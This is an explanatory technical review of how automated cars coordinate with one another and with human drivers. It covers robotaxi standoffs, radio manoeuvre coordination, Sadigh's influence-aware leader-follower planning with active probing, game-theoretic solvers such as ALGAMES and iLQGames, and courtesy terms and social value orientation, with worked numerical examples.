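The two cars succeeded in every run when they committed to the same equilibrium and in no runs when they committed to opposite ones, even though each car's plan was sound on its own. The priority rule succeeded in only 76 per cent of runs even when both cars used it. The failures occurred when the cars were almost equally close to the conflict area, where noise and delay could make them disagree about which had priority.

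A separate test shows another weakness of fixed roles. Two simulated robot arms had to move cubes across a shared table. When one arm always led, they finished in 11 of 20 trials, partly because the second arm kept waiting whenever the leader was held up. With opinion guidance, they finished in all 20.

Success in every run of a small simulation is limited evidence, since 100 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The cars also knew each other's destinations and worked from the same list of acceptable outcomes. Qi and colleagues gave each opinion-guided car its own random initial preference, which helped the two cars' opinions diverge. If both opinions started exactly equal and nothing disturbed them, they would return to zero under the model's equations and the tie would remain. Sensor noise would probably prevent that on a real road.

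The other car need not use the method, but it must cooperate in reaching one of the acceptable outcomes. Qi and colleagues' guarantee also covers only two vehicles at a time. With three or more, the equations do not ensure that the vehicles settle on compatible roles.

### Agreeing by radio

Cars that can exchange messages don't have to infer each other's intentions from motion. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and SAE, an engineering association, are standardising these exchanges under the name manoeuvre coordination. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) implements a version for lane changes in a motorway simulation.

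Every participating vehicle broadcasts its planned trajectory at least once a second. A car that needs help changing lanes sends a request to a particular vehicle every tenth of a second. If that vehicle accepts, it replies, and the first car confirms. If they don't reach agreement within half a second, the attempt lapses. Otherwise the helping vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its new speed, and the other car changes lanes once the gap is large enough, if the move is still safe. In the earlier merge example, widening the gap from 24 metres to 30 this way would take 3.5 seconds.

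Earlier systems usually sent the request only to the vehicle immediately behind the gap. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues let the car also ask vehicles further back, and found that 20 to 30 per cent of the coordinated lane changes then involved the second vehicle and about 0.5 per cent involved the third. The success rate stayed about the same.

Messages settle who goes first by giving the vehicles different roles, but a tie is still possible. Under this protocol, any reply other than an acceptance counts as a refusal, so two cars that send each other requests at the same moment might both give up. The messages carry vehicle identifiers, so a rule such as "the lower number goes first" could break the tie if every manufacturer adopted it.

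The larger obstacle is that both vehicles need the equipment. A vehicle without the radio and software cannot broadcast its plan, accept a request or confirm an agreement, so an automated car that meets one has to rely on its sensors and forecasts. If one vehicle in ten had the equipment and vehicles met at random, only one encounter in a hundred would involve two equipped vehicles. A robotaxi company could equip its whole fleet at once, but that would help only in encounters between its own cars.

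### Standoffs between robotaxis

Robotaxis have blocked one another on public roads, though most of the evidence is short videos that don't show what the planners computed. *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes a case from November 2024. Two Waymo cars were stuck behind a delivery van. A third, apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, had stopped with a fourth behind it. The closest match to the stop-and-start example is a clip of two Waymo cars that met head-on in a street wide enough for one. According to DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street*, both hesitated and repeatedly tried to edge past. That account comes from an airport-transfer firm's blog, a weak source.

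Other incidents have different explanations. In December 2025, millions of people watched a video of three Waymo cars blocking a San Francisco street. Waymo told KTVU that two of the cars had touched at low speed while making a multi-point turn (*Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*). Staff had to drive the cars away.

Qi and colleagues also cite a 2024 video of Waymo cars honking at one another as an example of deadlock in a car park. Press accounts of such honking in San Francisco that August describe a noise problem instead. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* explains that the cars sounded their horns when another vehicle reversed towards them, which set off chain reactions among parked robotaxis. According to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*, Waymo had intended the feature for public roads and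 changed the software. The cars were not competing for the same space, but the episode shows how a sensible response to other road users can cause problems when those road users are copies of the same car.

Robotaxis from different companies now meet as well. In November 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped nose to nose with a Tesla Cybercab, which could not reverse because a second Waymo was waiting behind it. A passenger quoted in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) said the first Waymo had turned into the wrong lane, so this standoff began with a driving error.

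A three-way standoff in Austin the month before looks more like a failure to coordinate. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, reports that pedestrians filmed a Waymo, a Cybercab and a car from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox facing one another. The Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji, in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), adds that parked cars lined both sides of the narrow street. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept creeping forward, and the Cybercab reversed to make room but went back and forth several times without clearing the way. Opinion guidance has no guarantee for three vehicles, and coordination by radio would have required all three companies to use the same protocol.

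## How can a car plan for the effect it has on another driver?

An automated car cannot rely on sharing a protocol with a human driver, but it can predict how the driver would respond to each plan it might follow and choose the plan with the best outcome given that response. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) developed an early and influential method for this in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They started from the premise that a car's actions affect other drivers "whether the car is aware of it or not".

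Sadigh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lane change on a poster about the work. The car merges behind the human driver if its planner treats the driver as a moving obstacle, but if the planner models the driver's response, the car merges ahead, predicting that the driver will brake.

### From a game to a leader and a follower

Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the method in full. It begins with a game in which the car and the human driver each have a reward, a number that rises as the driving gets better for them, and neither knows the other's reward exactly. Sadigh argues against solving this game directly because the computation is prohibitive and people do not work out equilibria when they drive. Even if they did, the problem of selecting among several equilibria would remain.

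The method therefore replaces the game with a leader-follower model. Let $x_0$ be the present state of both vehicles, $u_R$ the car's steering and pedal inputs over the next few moments, and $u_H$ the human driver's. The driver's reward is $R_H$ and the car's is $R_R$. The model assumes that the driver knows the car's plan and chooses the best response to it:

$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}\ R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H).$$

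The car then chooses its own plan with that response built in:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}\ R_R\bigl(x_0,\,u_R,\,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\bigr).$$

One optimisation is nested inside the other, so the planner has to recompute the human's predicted response for every plan it tests.

In this model, it is the human driver who treats the other vehicle as passive, taking the car's plan as given and adjusting to it. The driver also has to know that plan before the car carries it out. Sadigh defends this assumption by arguing that people can extrapolate a car's motion over a short horizon, but concedes that the model would not work well in adversarial situations.

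### Learning what a driver wants

To predict the driver's response, the planner needs the driver's reward $R_H$, which nobody can observe. Sadigh and colleagues estimated it by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain examples of someone's behaviour.

They assumed that the reward at each moment is a weighted sum of features, $r_H=w\cdot\phi$. The features $\phi$ describe how close the driver's car is to the edges of the road and the middle of its lane, how its speed compares with the limit, whether it points along the road, and how close it is to the other car. The last feature extends farther ahead of and behind the other car than to its sides. The weights $w$ express how much the driver cares about each feature, and the method has to find them.

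People do not drive perfectly, so the method treats better trajectories as more likely rather than certain:

$$P(u_H\mid x_0,w)=\frac{\exp\bigl(R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)\bigr)}{\int \exp\bigl(R_H(x_0,u_R,\tilde u_H)\bigr)\,d\tilde u_H}.$$

A trajectory whose total reward is one unit higher is thus about 2.7 times as likely. The method picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. Computing the integral exactly would mean covering everything the driver could have done, which is too much, so Sadigh used a version that requires each recorded trajectory to be good only compared with similar ones.

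The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on preset routes. In the first experiments, the planner used that person's preferences to predict everybody else.

### The gradient through the driver's choice

The planner improves its plan in small steps, so it has to know how a small change in the plan affects the car's reward. There are two effects:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

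The first term is the direct effect, which a planner with a fixed forecast would also compute. The second, the influence term, captures the change in the driver's response and what that change is worth to the car.

No formula gives $u_H^*$, which makes its derivative hard to find. Sadigh and colleagues got round this with implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, a small change in the driver's own inputs brings no gain, so $\partial R_H/\partial u_H=0$. This has to stay true when the car's plan changes, and differentiating it gives

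$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

Suppose, for example, that the car wants to merge ahead of another driver. Let $r$ be the speed, in metres a second, that the driver would have to lose to keep a comfortable gap, so a tighter merge has a larger $r$. Let $h$ be the speed the driver actually loses. The driver dislikes both slowing down and being too close, so let $R_H=-h^2-(r-h)^2$. The two second derivatives are $-4$ and $2$, so the formula gives $\tfrac12$, and the driver slows by half of $r$.

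Suppose the car's reward is $R_R=2r-(r-h)^2$, where $2r$ rewards the time saved by a tighter merge and $(r-h)^2$ penalises dangerous closeness. A planner with a fixed forecast that the driver will not slow down sets $h=0$ and chooses $r=1$. A planner that uses both terms of the gradient models the driver's response, so it chooses $r=4$, a merge four times as demanding, and predicts that the driver will slow by 2 m/s.

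The method runs in close to real time, but it finds only a local optimum.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues first gave the car rewards for particular effects on the other driver. When they rewarded it for slowing the driver down, it pulled in front. When they rewarded it for moving the driver sideways, it blocked two lanes so that the driver took the third. When they rewarded it for getting the human to cross a junction first, it backed up slightly. Nobody had programmed this as a signal. The driver model penalises crossing less when the car is further away, which is presumably why the optimiser produced this behaviour.

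They then tested whether real people would respond the same way. Ten people with at least two years' driving experience used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car shown from above on a screen. In the control condition, the automated car's reward covered only safe and fast driving. In the experimental condition, it also included the desired effect on the human.

People drove more slowly when the car was planning to slow them down, moved to the intended side, and crossed the junction first more often when the car backed up ($p\le0.001$ in every comparison). Their reactions were less exact than those of a simulated driver that matched the model perfectly.

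The study is good evidence that a planner can influence people's behaviour with a crude model of them, but much weaker evidence that the car drives better as a result. The researchers measured effects on the human driver, such as slowing down, which are rarely the goal of driving. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, an extended account of the work, that the car is also more efficient than one that treats the human as a moving obstacle. A later summary in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the driving as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". A top-down simulator cannot establish whether the driving is safer, because nobody gets hurt in it and people may brake, or refuse to brake, more readily than on a road.

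### Edging over to find out who is driving

One set of preferences doesn't fit every driver, because some brake for a merging car and others never do. The second part of Sadigh's method lets the car learn which kind of driver it has met, and choose actions that reveal this sooner.

The planner keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each type of driver $\theta$, and updates it after every action it sees:

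$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\ \propto\ b_t(\theta)\,P(u_H^t\mid x_t,u_R,\theta).$$

Suppose another driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. Both types hold their speed while the car stays in its lane, so the planner cannot tell which type it faces. If the car edges towards the driver's lane, suppose an attentive driver brakes nine times in ten and a distracted one twice in ten. The probability that the driver is attentive then rises to 82 per cent if the driver brakes and falls to 11 per cent otherwise.

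To make the car seek out such reactions, Sadigh added a bonus for reducing uncertainty:

$$r_{\text{augmented}}=\lambda\bigl(H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\bigr)+r_R.$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the planner assigns all probability to one driver type. In the example, edging over reduces entropy from 1 bit to about 0.6 on average, while staying in lane leaves it at 1. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the car will give up for information.

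Control engineers call this problem dual control, a term from the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum's work around 1960. A controller that does not fully know the system it controls must both steer the system and learn how it behaves, and the best action for one may be poor for the other. With an exact solution, the car would probe the other driver only when what it learned could improve its later driving. That solution is too hard to compute here, so Sadigh used the bonus and set $\lambda$ by experiment. But the bonus rewards the car for information even when the car has no use for that information, so a car with a large $\lambda$ might bother a driver it has no need to pass.

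Three kinds of probe emerged: edging towards the next lane, braking lightly in front of the other car, and inching into a junction. Eight people then drove the other car, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The planner that probed identified the driver's state significantly more accurately than one that only watched, whether the driver was attentive or distracted. It also backed off from distracted drivers, returning to its own lane or reversing out of the junction.

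The method could also estimate what a driver wanted to do. In one simulation, the car slowed and shifted away from a neighbouring driver to see whether that driver wanted to merge. This led the driver to merge sooner, even though the car's reward did not include helping other drivers.

The test was easy in one respect, because there were only two types of driver and the participants acted out one or the other. Sadigh modelled the distracted type by lowering the learned weight on avoiding collisions. On a road, such a planner might misclassify an attentive driver who deliberately refuses to give way as distracted. Probing can also be dangerous. Sadigh reports that the reward for safety and progress sometimes did not restrain the car enough, and the car came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or even hit it.

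Later researchers also used probing. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car tests how fast the driver behind would like to go. A planner that relies only on observation misjudges this, because a driver stuck behind the car has to match its speed and seems content to. Once the planner has identified a driver who wants to go faster, the car slows down beside a wide gap in the next lane, and the driver moves into it.

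### Giving the other driver a say

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) criticised the 2016 paper's model of the driver as a compliant follower. Three of them, including Sadigh, had worked on that paper. They pointed out that the earlier method reverses the roles in ordinary predict-then-plan systems, so that the human accommodates the car entirely and never tries to influence it. The assumption that the driver knows the car's plan is also realistic only over very short horizons.

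Fisac and colleagues' planner has two levels. The upper level models the interaction as a five-second game with ten half-second steps. At each step, the driver sees only the car's current action and can respond in a way that affects the car's next move. The car still moves first within each step, which gives it an advantage it would not have if both moved at once. To make the game solvable, they described the two vehicles with four numbers: the distance between them along the road, their difference in speed, and each one's position across the road. They divided these into about 227,000 combinations and calculated the long-term value $V$ of each combination to the car by working backwards from the end of the game.

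The lower level plans the actual steering and braking, but only half a second ahead, and adds the value of the position it will have reached by the end:

$$R_R=r_0+r_1+\dots+r_M+V\bigl(g(x_M)\bigr).$$

Here $r_k$ is the car's reward at step $k$, $x_M$ is the detailed state of both vehicles at the last step of the short plan, and $g$ turns that state into the four numbers. The planner can look $V$ up in a table, so planning for the long term adds little computation while the car is driving.

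The driver in the upper game need not respond perfectly. The probability of each response $a_H$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_H)$, where $Q_H$ measures how good that response is for the driver and $\beta$ is the planner's confidence in its model. If braking is worth two units more than holding speed, the probability that the driver brakes is 88 per cent at $\beta=1$ and 65 per cent at $\beta=0.3$. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the car went past at $\beta=1$ and stayed behind when $\beta$ was below 0.3.

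Fisac and colleagues compared this two-level planner with its short-range lower level alone on a simulated two-lane motorway. In an easy merge, both got in front of the human's car, but the two-level planner did so faster. In a harder merge, where the autonomous car started behind the human's, the short-range planner overtook but never merged, while the two-level planner completed the manoeuvre. When the autonomous car started behind the human in the same lane, the short-range planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. A two-level planner that assumed the human would keep to the left lane overtook on the right, reaching almost 40 m/s. A version that allowed for the human changing lanes came up close behind to press the driver to move over, and went round only if the driver didn't.

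A longer planning horizon does not fully explain these results. Fisac and colleagues extended the short-range planner to two seconds and started its search from several manoeuvres, and it still failed to overtake. It did worse against a driver who held a constant 24 m/s. At every step it predicted that the driver would speed up out of its way, then had to brake abruptly when the driver did not.

Fisac and colleagues also tested Sadigh and colleagues' influence term in the lower level of the planner. Without the term, the planner holds the human's predicted response fixed while it improves the car's plan, then updates the response and repeats. When the term was included, the car in the harder scenario tried to merge before it had passed the human, and the two collided. The term made no difference in other situations and took a lot of computation, so they left it out.

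The merge example above shows why the term can make a car aggressive. Without the term, the calculation settles at $r=2$, between the cautious plan and the bold one. The table gives the car's reward for each plan when the driver responds as the model predicts and when the driver does not slow down at all.

| How the planner treats the driver's response | Demand on the driver, $r$ | Reward if the driver responds | Reward if the driver holds speed |
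|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed forecast that the driver holds speed | 1 m/s | 1.75 | 1 |
| Updates the response but omits the influence term | 2 m/s | 3 | 0 |
| Includes the influence term | 4 m/s | 4 | −8 |

The boldest plan is best if the driver is certain to respond, but it beats the middle plan only if the chance of a response is above 89 per cent. The calculation with the influence term is correct for the model, but it depends most heavily on the part of the model most likely to be wrong.

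These simulations involved no real people. The simulated driver could accurately predict the car's motion over the next half second. The car was rewarded for going slightly faster than the simulated driver and for being in front, which encouraged it to overtake. The simulations included only two vehicles, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) applies the leader-follower model to traffic, with automated cars that nudge human drivers into an arrangement that uses the road better. Each car accounts for its influence on only one human driver and treats all other vehicles as passive, with their actions fixed.

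### Drivers who stop yielding

A leader-follower planner can also predict a driver's behaviour correctly at first and wrongly later. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people meet such a car repeatedly. The car used the same kind of model as Sadigh and colleagues' and aimed to slow the human down. Participants scored points for making progress and avoiding crashes, and met the car 12 times each on a motorway, at a junction and at a roundabout.

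Forty-five people watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. By the end they passed significantly more often than at the beginning. The change was clear on the motorway and at the junction but not at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start. Ten others drove with a wheel and pedals, and they also got significantly further in their last encounters than in their first. These drivers had practised without the automated car until they reliably got expert scores, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the improvement; they had learned what the car would do and how to avoid it.

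Drivers on real roads don't meet the same car 36 times in an hour, but local drivers could get similar practice with a robotaxi fleet whose cars all run the same planner. If that practice led them to stop yielding, a planner that always expects people to yield would become overconfident.

Sadigh's dissertation describes a program that searches for driver behaviour within a set distance of the learned model that would still cause a collision. It found such behaviour in a driving example. Engineers can use the program to detect when a plan depends too closely on the model, but only for drivers who fall within the chosen distance.

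### Influence and manipulation

The other objection is ethical. In the 2016 study, the car got in people's way because it was rewarded for slowing them down, and they gained nothing from it. *Maximizing Road Capacity* itself says that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver's actions.

The usual defence of planning to influence other drivers is that all driving influences others. Sagheb and colleagues call this influence inevitable, and point out that a car that always yields may teach people to drive aggressively around it. This is a good answer to the claim that a planner with fixed forecasts leaves other people alone, but it does not justify every kind of influence that works. Indicating and tailgating both influence other drivers, for example, but most people would object only to tailgating. Fisac and colleagues' planner tailgated without being programmed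 to, although its reward included safety.

Fisac and colleagues answer that aggression depends on the objective that the designer chooses, which can include other people's comfort and safety. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, put this into practice. They observe that selfish objectives did little harm while planners used fixed forecasts, because those planners stayed out of everyone's way. Once a planner can predict that people will yield, a selfish objective leads it to cut them off. Sun and colleagues kept the best-response model and changed what the car optimises:

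$$C_R=C_R^{\text{self}}+\lambda_c\,\max\bigl\{0,\ C_H-C_H^{\text{alt}}\bigr\}.$$

$C_R^{\text{self}}$ is the car's own cost, $C_H$ is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the driver's cost in some alternative. The car is penalised for any inconvenience it adds, at a rate set by $\lambda_c$, but gets no reward for making the driver better off than in the alternative.

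In simulated lane changes, a selfish car pulled in close and made the human brake. With a higher courtesy weight $\lambda_c$, it left a larger gap, and when the human was driving slightly faster, it merged behind. When turning left, a selfish car forced oncoming traffic to brake, while a courteous one waited. The courtesy term also helped reproduce recorded human driving on American roads, which suggests that people already drive with something like it.

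The difficult choice is which alternative to compare the car's behaviour with. Sun and colleagues tried three: the car is absent, the car does all it can to help, or the car carries on as before. In one scenario, a human wants to turn right into the path of the automated car. If the alternative is that the car carries on, the human would have had to wait anyway, so a courteous car goes first. Under either of the other two, it slows down and lets the human in. The mathematics does not determine which alternative is fair, and a right-of-way rule may be a better guide than any of them.

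Sagheb and colleagues' newer planner counters fading influence by modelling how people adapt and choosing actions that will keep working on them. Twenty people drove against it 30 times on a motorway and 30 times at a junction, and it continued to slow them down or cross ahead of them after the older method had stopped working. It also caused fewer collisions than the older method at the junction. But participants found it harder to predict and felt that they had to change their own driving more. In a related test, a drone that crossed people's paths had to back away from them less often when the researchers rewarded it for keeping people unsure of its aims.

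Other drivers need to know what a car will do in order to stay clear of it, so its behaviour should be easy to predict. Sun and colleagues' courtesy term would not necessarily ensure this, because it measures the other driver's cost and does not directly account for whether that driver can predict the car's actions.

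## How do game-theoretic planners make other drivers' choices part of the problem?

A leader-follower planner gives the automated car the first move and assumes the other driver will adapt. A planner that looks for a Nash equilibrium has no first mover. It gives every vehicle its own goals and searches for a set of plans in which no vehicle could do better by changing only its own plan. The automated car then follows its plan from that set and uses the others to forecast the traffic. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), in *ALGAMES*, prefer this approach because it treats all the players equally. They also report that it produced more natural behaviour than a leader-follower model when each vehicle commits to a whole trajectory in advance.

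The ego vehicle does the entire calculation itself, using its own estimates of what the other drivers want. Those drivers do not have to follow the plans it assigns to them.

### The driving game

In Käfer and colleagues' motorway method, IBR-GCS (iterative best response on graphs of convex sets), each vehicle $i$ has a cost $J_i$ and chooses its plan $\theta_i$ from a feasible set $\Theta_i(\theta_{-i})$. This set depends on the other vehicles' plans $\theta_{-i}$ because vehicles in the same lane must keep a minimum distance.

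A set of plans $\theta^*$ is a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every vehicle $i$,

$$J_i(\theta_i^*,\theta_{-i}^*)\ \le\ J_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}^*)\qquad\text{for all }\ \theta_i\in\Theta_i(\theta_{-i}^*).$$

The equilibrium condition compares a car's plan only with plans that are feasible while the other cars' plans stay the same. A driver might prefer a stretch of road that another car occupies, but the equilibrium still holds because that stretch isn't available.

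Käfer and colleagues also assume that costs are separable, meaning that each car's cost depends only on its own plan. A car's cost therefore doesn't rise when it delays another car or drives close to one, as long as it keeps the minimum distance, and the cars affect one another only by taking up space on the road.

### Why taking turns settles down

The cars replan in turn, and it isn't obvious that this ever ends, since one car's new plan might make the next car's plan obsolete, and so on round the group. Separable costs prevent this. Let $\Phi$ be the sum of all the costs:

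$$\Phi(\theta)=\sum_i J_i(\theta_i).$$

When one car changes its plan, the other costs in the total $\Phi$ stay the same, so $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as that car's own cost. Game theorists call $\Phi$ a potential function, and they call a game that has one a potential game.

When a car finds its exact best response, its new plan never has a higher cost than its old one, which is still available because the other cars had to stay clear of it when they replanned. The total cost therefore never rises. It also cannot keep falling by a fixed amount, because none of the costs is negative. The program stops when a full round of turns, or sweep, changes the total by less than a set tolerance.

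The argument can fail if drivers' costs depend on one another. Suppose pulling in close to a car lowers a lorry driver's cost by 1 but raises the car driver's cost by 3, because the car driver dislikes being crowded. The lorry's best response then raises the total cost by 2, so we can no longer use the total to show that the plans are settling, and the vehicles might replan indefinitely.

In practice, each update may fall slightly short of the best response because the planner solves a relaxed version of the problem. Suppose each update's cost is at most $\bar\epsilon$ above that of the best response. Käfer and colleagues derive that, in the long run, no car can then save more than $\bar\epsilon$ by changing its plan. If a car could save $\bar\epsilon+\eta$ at its turn, even an imperfect update would save at least $\eta$, and the total would fall by that much. Such drops cannot continue forever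 because the total cannot go below zero.

The proof needs every update to leave a car's plan no worse than before, but it doesn't state this condition. An imperfect update could produce a slightly worse plan, and such losses could cancel out the cost reductions. A program can prevent this by keeping the old plan whenever the new one has a higher cost. Guaranteeing $\bar\epsilon$ is harder. Käfer and colleagues acknowledge that the relaxed problem can be arbitrarily far from the exact one in special cases, such as when costs are symmetric.

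Their six-car simulation had four lanes. Two of the cars had to merge with the other four because their lane ended, and the cars overtook one another on the way to their preferred lanes. Planning 9 seconds of driving (30 steps of 0.3 seconds) took two sweeps and 297 seconds of computing, about 33 times as long as the driving itself. Käfer and colleagues expect to save time by reusing parts of each graph, since most of it stays the same from one sweep to the next.

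The study also includes 100 simulations of four cars on three lanes, with random starting positions, speeds and preferences. The total cost fell with every sweep. The theory predicts this for exact best responses, so the result mainly confirms that the relaxation worked well. All the simulated cars followed the plans the method computed for them, and the study doesn't compare the method with a planner that uses fixed forecasts. It therefore doesn't show whether the method would help a car among human drivers.

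### One merge with two equilibria

Taking turns can lead to the worse of two equilibria. In the earlier merge example, the ego vehicle can enter the lane only if the rear car slows slightly to open a gap. Käfer and colleagues do not work through this case, and the costs below are invented, but the result follows from their definitions.

Suppose the ego vehicle's cost over the plan is 10 units if it stays in its old lane and 4 if it merges. The rear driver's cost is 0 for holding speed and 1 for easing off. The table shows both costs and their sum.

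| | Rear car holds speed | Rear car eases off |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle waits** | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| **Ego vehicle merges** | Not feasible | 4 + 1 = 5 |

If the method starts with the ego vehicle waiting and the rear car holding its speed, the ego vehicle has no gap on its turn and must keep waiting. Nobody is in the rear car's way when its turn comes, so easing off would add a penalty of 1 unit and bring the driver no benefit. Neither plan changes, and the method stops at a total of 10.

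The outcome in which the ego vehicle merges and the rear car slows down is also an equilibrium, with a total cost of only 5. The ego vehicle's cost would rise from 4 to 10 if it didn't merge, and the rear car cannot return to its old speed without breaking the distance rule. But the method cannot move to this equilibrium because both cars would have to change their plans at once, and it changes one plan at a time.

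The starting plans and the order of turns can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose the calculation starts with the ego vehicle waiting and the rear car already slowing down. If the ego vehicle replans first, it takes the gap and the total ends at 5, but if the rear car replans first, it speeds up again and the total ends at 10. Käfer and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can depend on both choices, and suggest trying random or priority-based orders.

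A planner that settles on the worse equilibrium predicts that the rear driver will not make room, just as a constant-velocity forecast would. The equilibrium ensures only that the plans are consistent with one another. The planner finds it without estimating how the rear driver would respond if the ego vehicle indicated or edged over, an estimate that is the main thing a passive planner leaves out.

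Making the ego vehicle the game's leader would be unsafe. Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out that in an open-loop game with separable costs, the leader ignores the collision constraints and the follower has to satisfy them. The ego vehicle would merge and leave the driver behind to brake.

### Solving for all the cars at once

ALGAMES, the solver that Le Cleac'h and colleagues developed, updates all the plans together instead of taking turns. At an equilibrium, no car can gain from a small change to its own plan. The solver writes this condition as an equation for each car and solves all the equations at once. For car $i$ it uses the function

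$$L_i=J_i+\mu_i^{\top}D+\lambda^{\top}C+\tfrac12\,C^{\top}I_\rho\,C.$$

$D$ measures how far the plans depart from the vehicles' physics, and $C$ measures how far they break the collision and road limits. The multipliers $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$ weight these violations, and the last term is a penalty that grows each round. The solver searches for plans that obey the physics and make the gradient of every $L_i$ zero, then updates the multipliers and repeats.

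All the cars have the same multiplier $\lambda$ for a shared constraint. If their costs are separable, the equations are the same as those for minimising the sum of the costs, at least among similar plans. In the merge example, the solver can therefore predict that the rear driver will ease off to let the ego vehicle in. It bases this prediction on which way of sharing the effort to avoid a collision has the lowest total cost, not on any evidence about this driver.

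In Le Cleac'h and colleagues' simulations of a crowded motorway, the car using ALGAMES merged between two others with little disruption. A car with an ordinary predict-then-plan controller found no feasible path, slowed considerably and waited for three cars to pass. The simulations assume the planner has a fairly good estimate of what the surrounding drivers want. On a real road, it would have to infer this from their motion.

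ALGAMES is fast enough for driving with few vehicles. It took 89 milliseconds on average to solve a merge with three vehicles and 860 milliseconds with four. When it started each calculation from its previous plan, it could replan more than 60 times a second. It converged in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 merges with slightly different starting positions. Most failures began with a poor first guess, in which the car behind drove through the one in front, and the solver could not correct this.

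Fridovich-Keil, one of Käfer's co-authors, had earlier worked on a different fast solver, iLQGames. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) describes how it replaces the hard game with a series of easy ones. The program simulates all the players under their current strategies, then approximates the physics with linear equations and the costs with quadratic ones near the resulting trajectories. A computer can quickly solve this approximate game exactly by working backwards from the final time step. The program moves all the strategies a small step towards that solution and repeats the process.

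The two solvers also differ in what they compute. ALGAMES finds open-loop plans, which fix each car's steering and acceleration for several seconds ahead. iLQGames finds feedback strategies, which are rules for reacting to what happens:

$$u_i(t)=\hat u_i(t)-P_i(t)\bigl(x(t)-\hat x(t)\bigr)-\alpha_i(t).$$

Here $\hat u_i$ is the planned control, $x$ is the actual state of all the vehicles, and $\hat x$ is the expected state. The matrix $P_i$ specifies how player $i$ reacts to a difference between $x$ and $\hat x$, and $\alpha_i$ is a correction that shrinks to zero as the program converges. For example, the rear car's $P_i$ can make it brake if the ego vehicle drifts towards the next lane. The program solves for all the players' rules together, so the ego vehicle's strategy accounts for that reaction. Feedback games can therefore represent influence on other drivers, unlike open-loop equilibria.

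In Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' simulation, iLQGames took less than a quarter of a second to plan for an intersection with two cars and a pedestrian. It also guided a small wheeled robot across a room with two people in it, computing each new plan in under 50 milliseconds. When one person turned sharply and unexpectedly, the robot changed its path. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues warn that the strategies may be less cautious than those of other planners, because the model assumes that people are also trying to avoid the robot.

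Le Cleac'h and colleagues found that their solver was about three times faster than iLQGames on the randomised merges, but slightly slower in the timing test with four merging vehicles. Neither solver is guaranteed to find an equilibrium from every starting point. A result from iLQGames may not be an equilibrium of the original game, because the quadratic approximation leaves out some of the ways one player's actions affect another's costs.

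The starting guess also affects which solution the planner finds. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people swapping places in a narrow hallway and started their program from 500 random sets of strategies. Nearly all the runs ended in one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. If an automated car computes one of these patterns, the people around it may expect a different one.

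### Drivers who care about others

Many drivers would let the ego vehicle in out of courtesy, which separable costs leave out. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues added it in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), using a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. The measure is an angle $\varphi$ that describes how a person weighs their own outcome against someone else's. In terms of costs, driver $i$ facing driver $j$ minimises

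$$\cos\varphi_i\;J_i+\sin\varphi_i\;J_j.$$

An angle describes how a driver weighs their own cost against the other driver's. At 0 degrees the driver is selfish, at 45 degrees both costs count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other driver's cost counts. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who would accept some cost to hold the other back. The automated car estimates the angle from how the other driver moves.

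In the merge example, easing off makes the rear driver 1 unit worse off and the ego vehicle 6 units better off if it then merges. Easing off is worthwhile for the rear driver if $6\sin\varphi>\cos\varphi$, which means $\varphi$ above about 9.5 degrees, so even a slightly courteous driver would do it.

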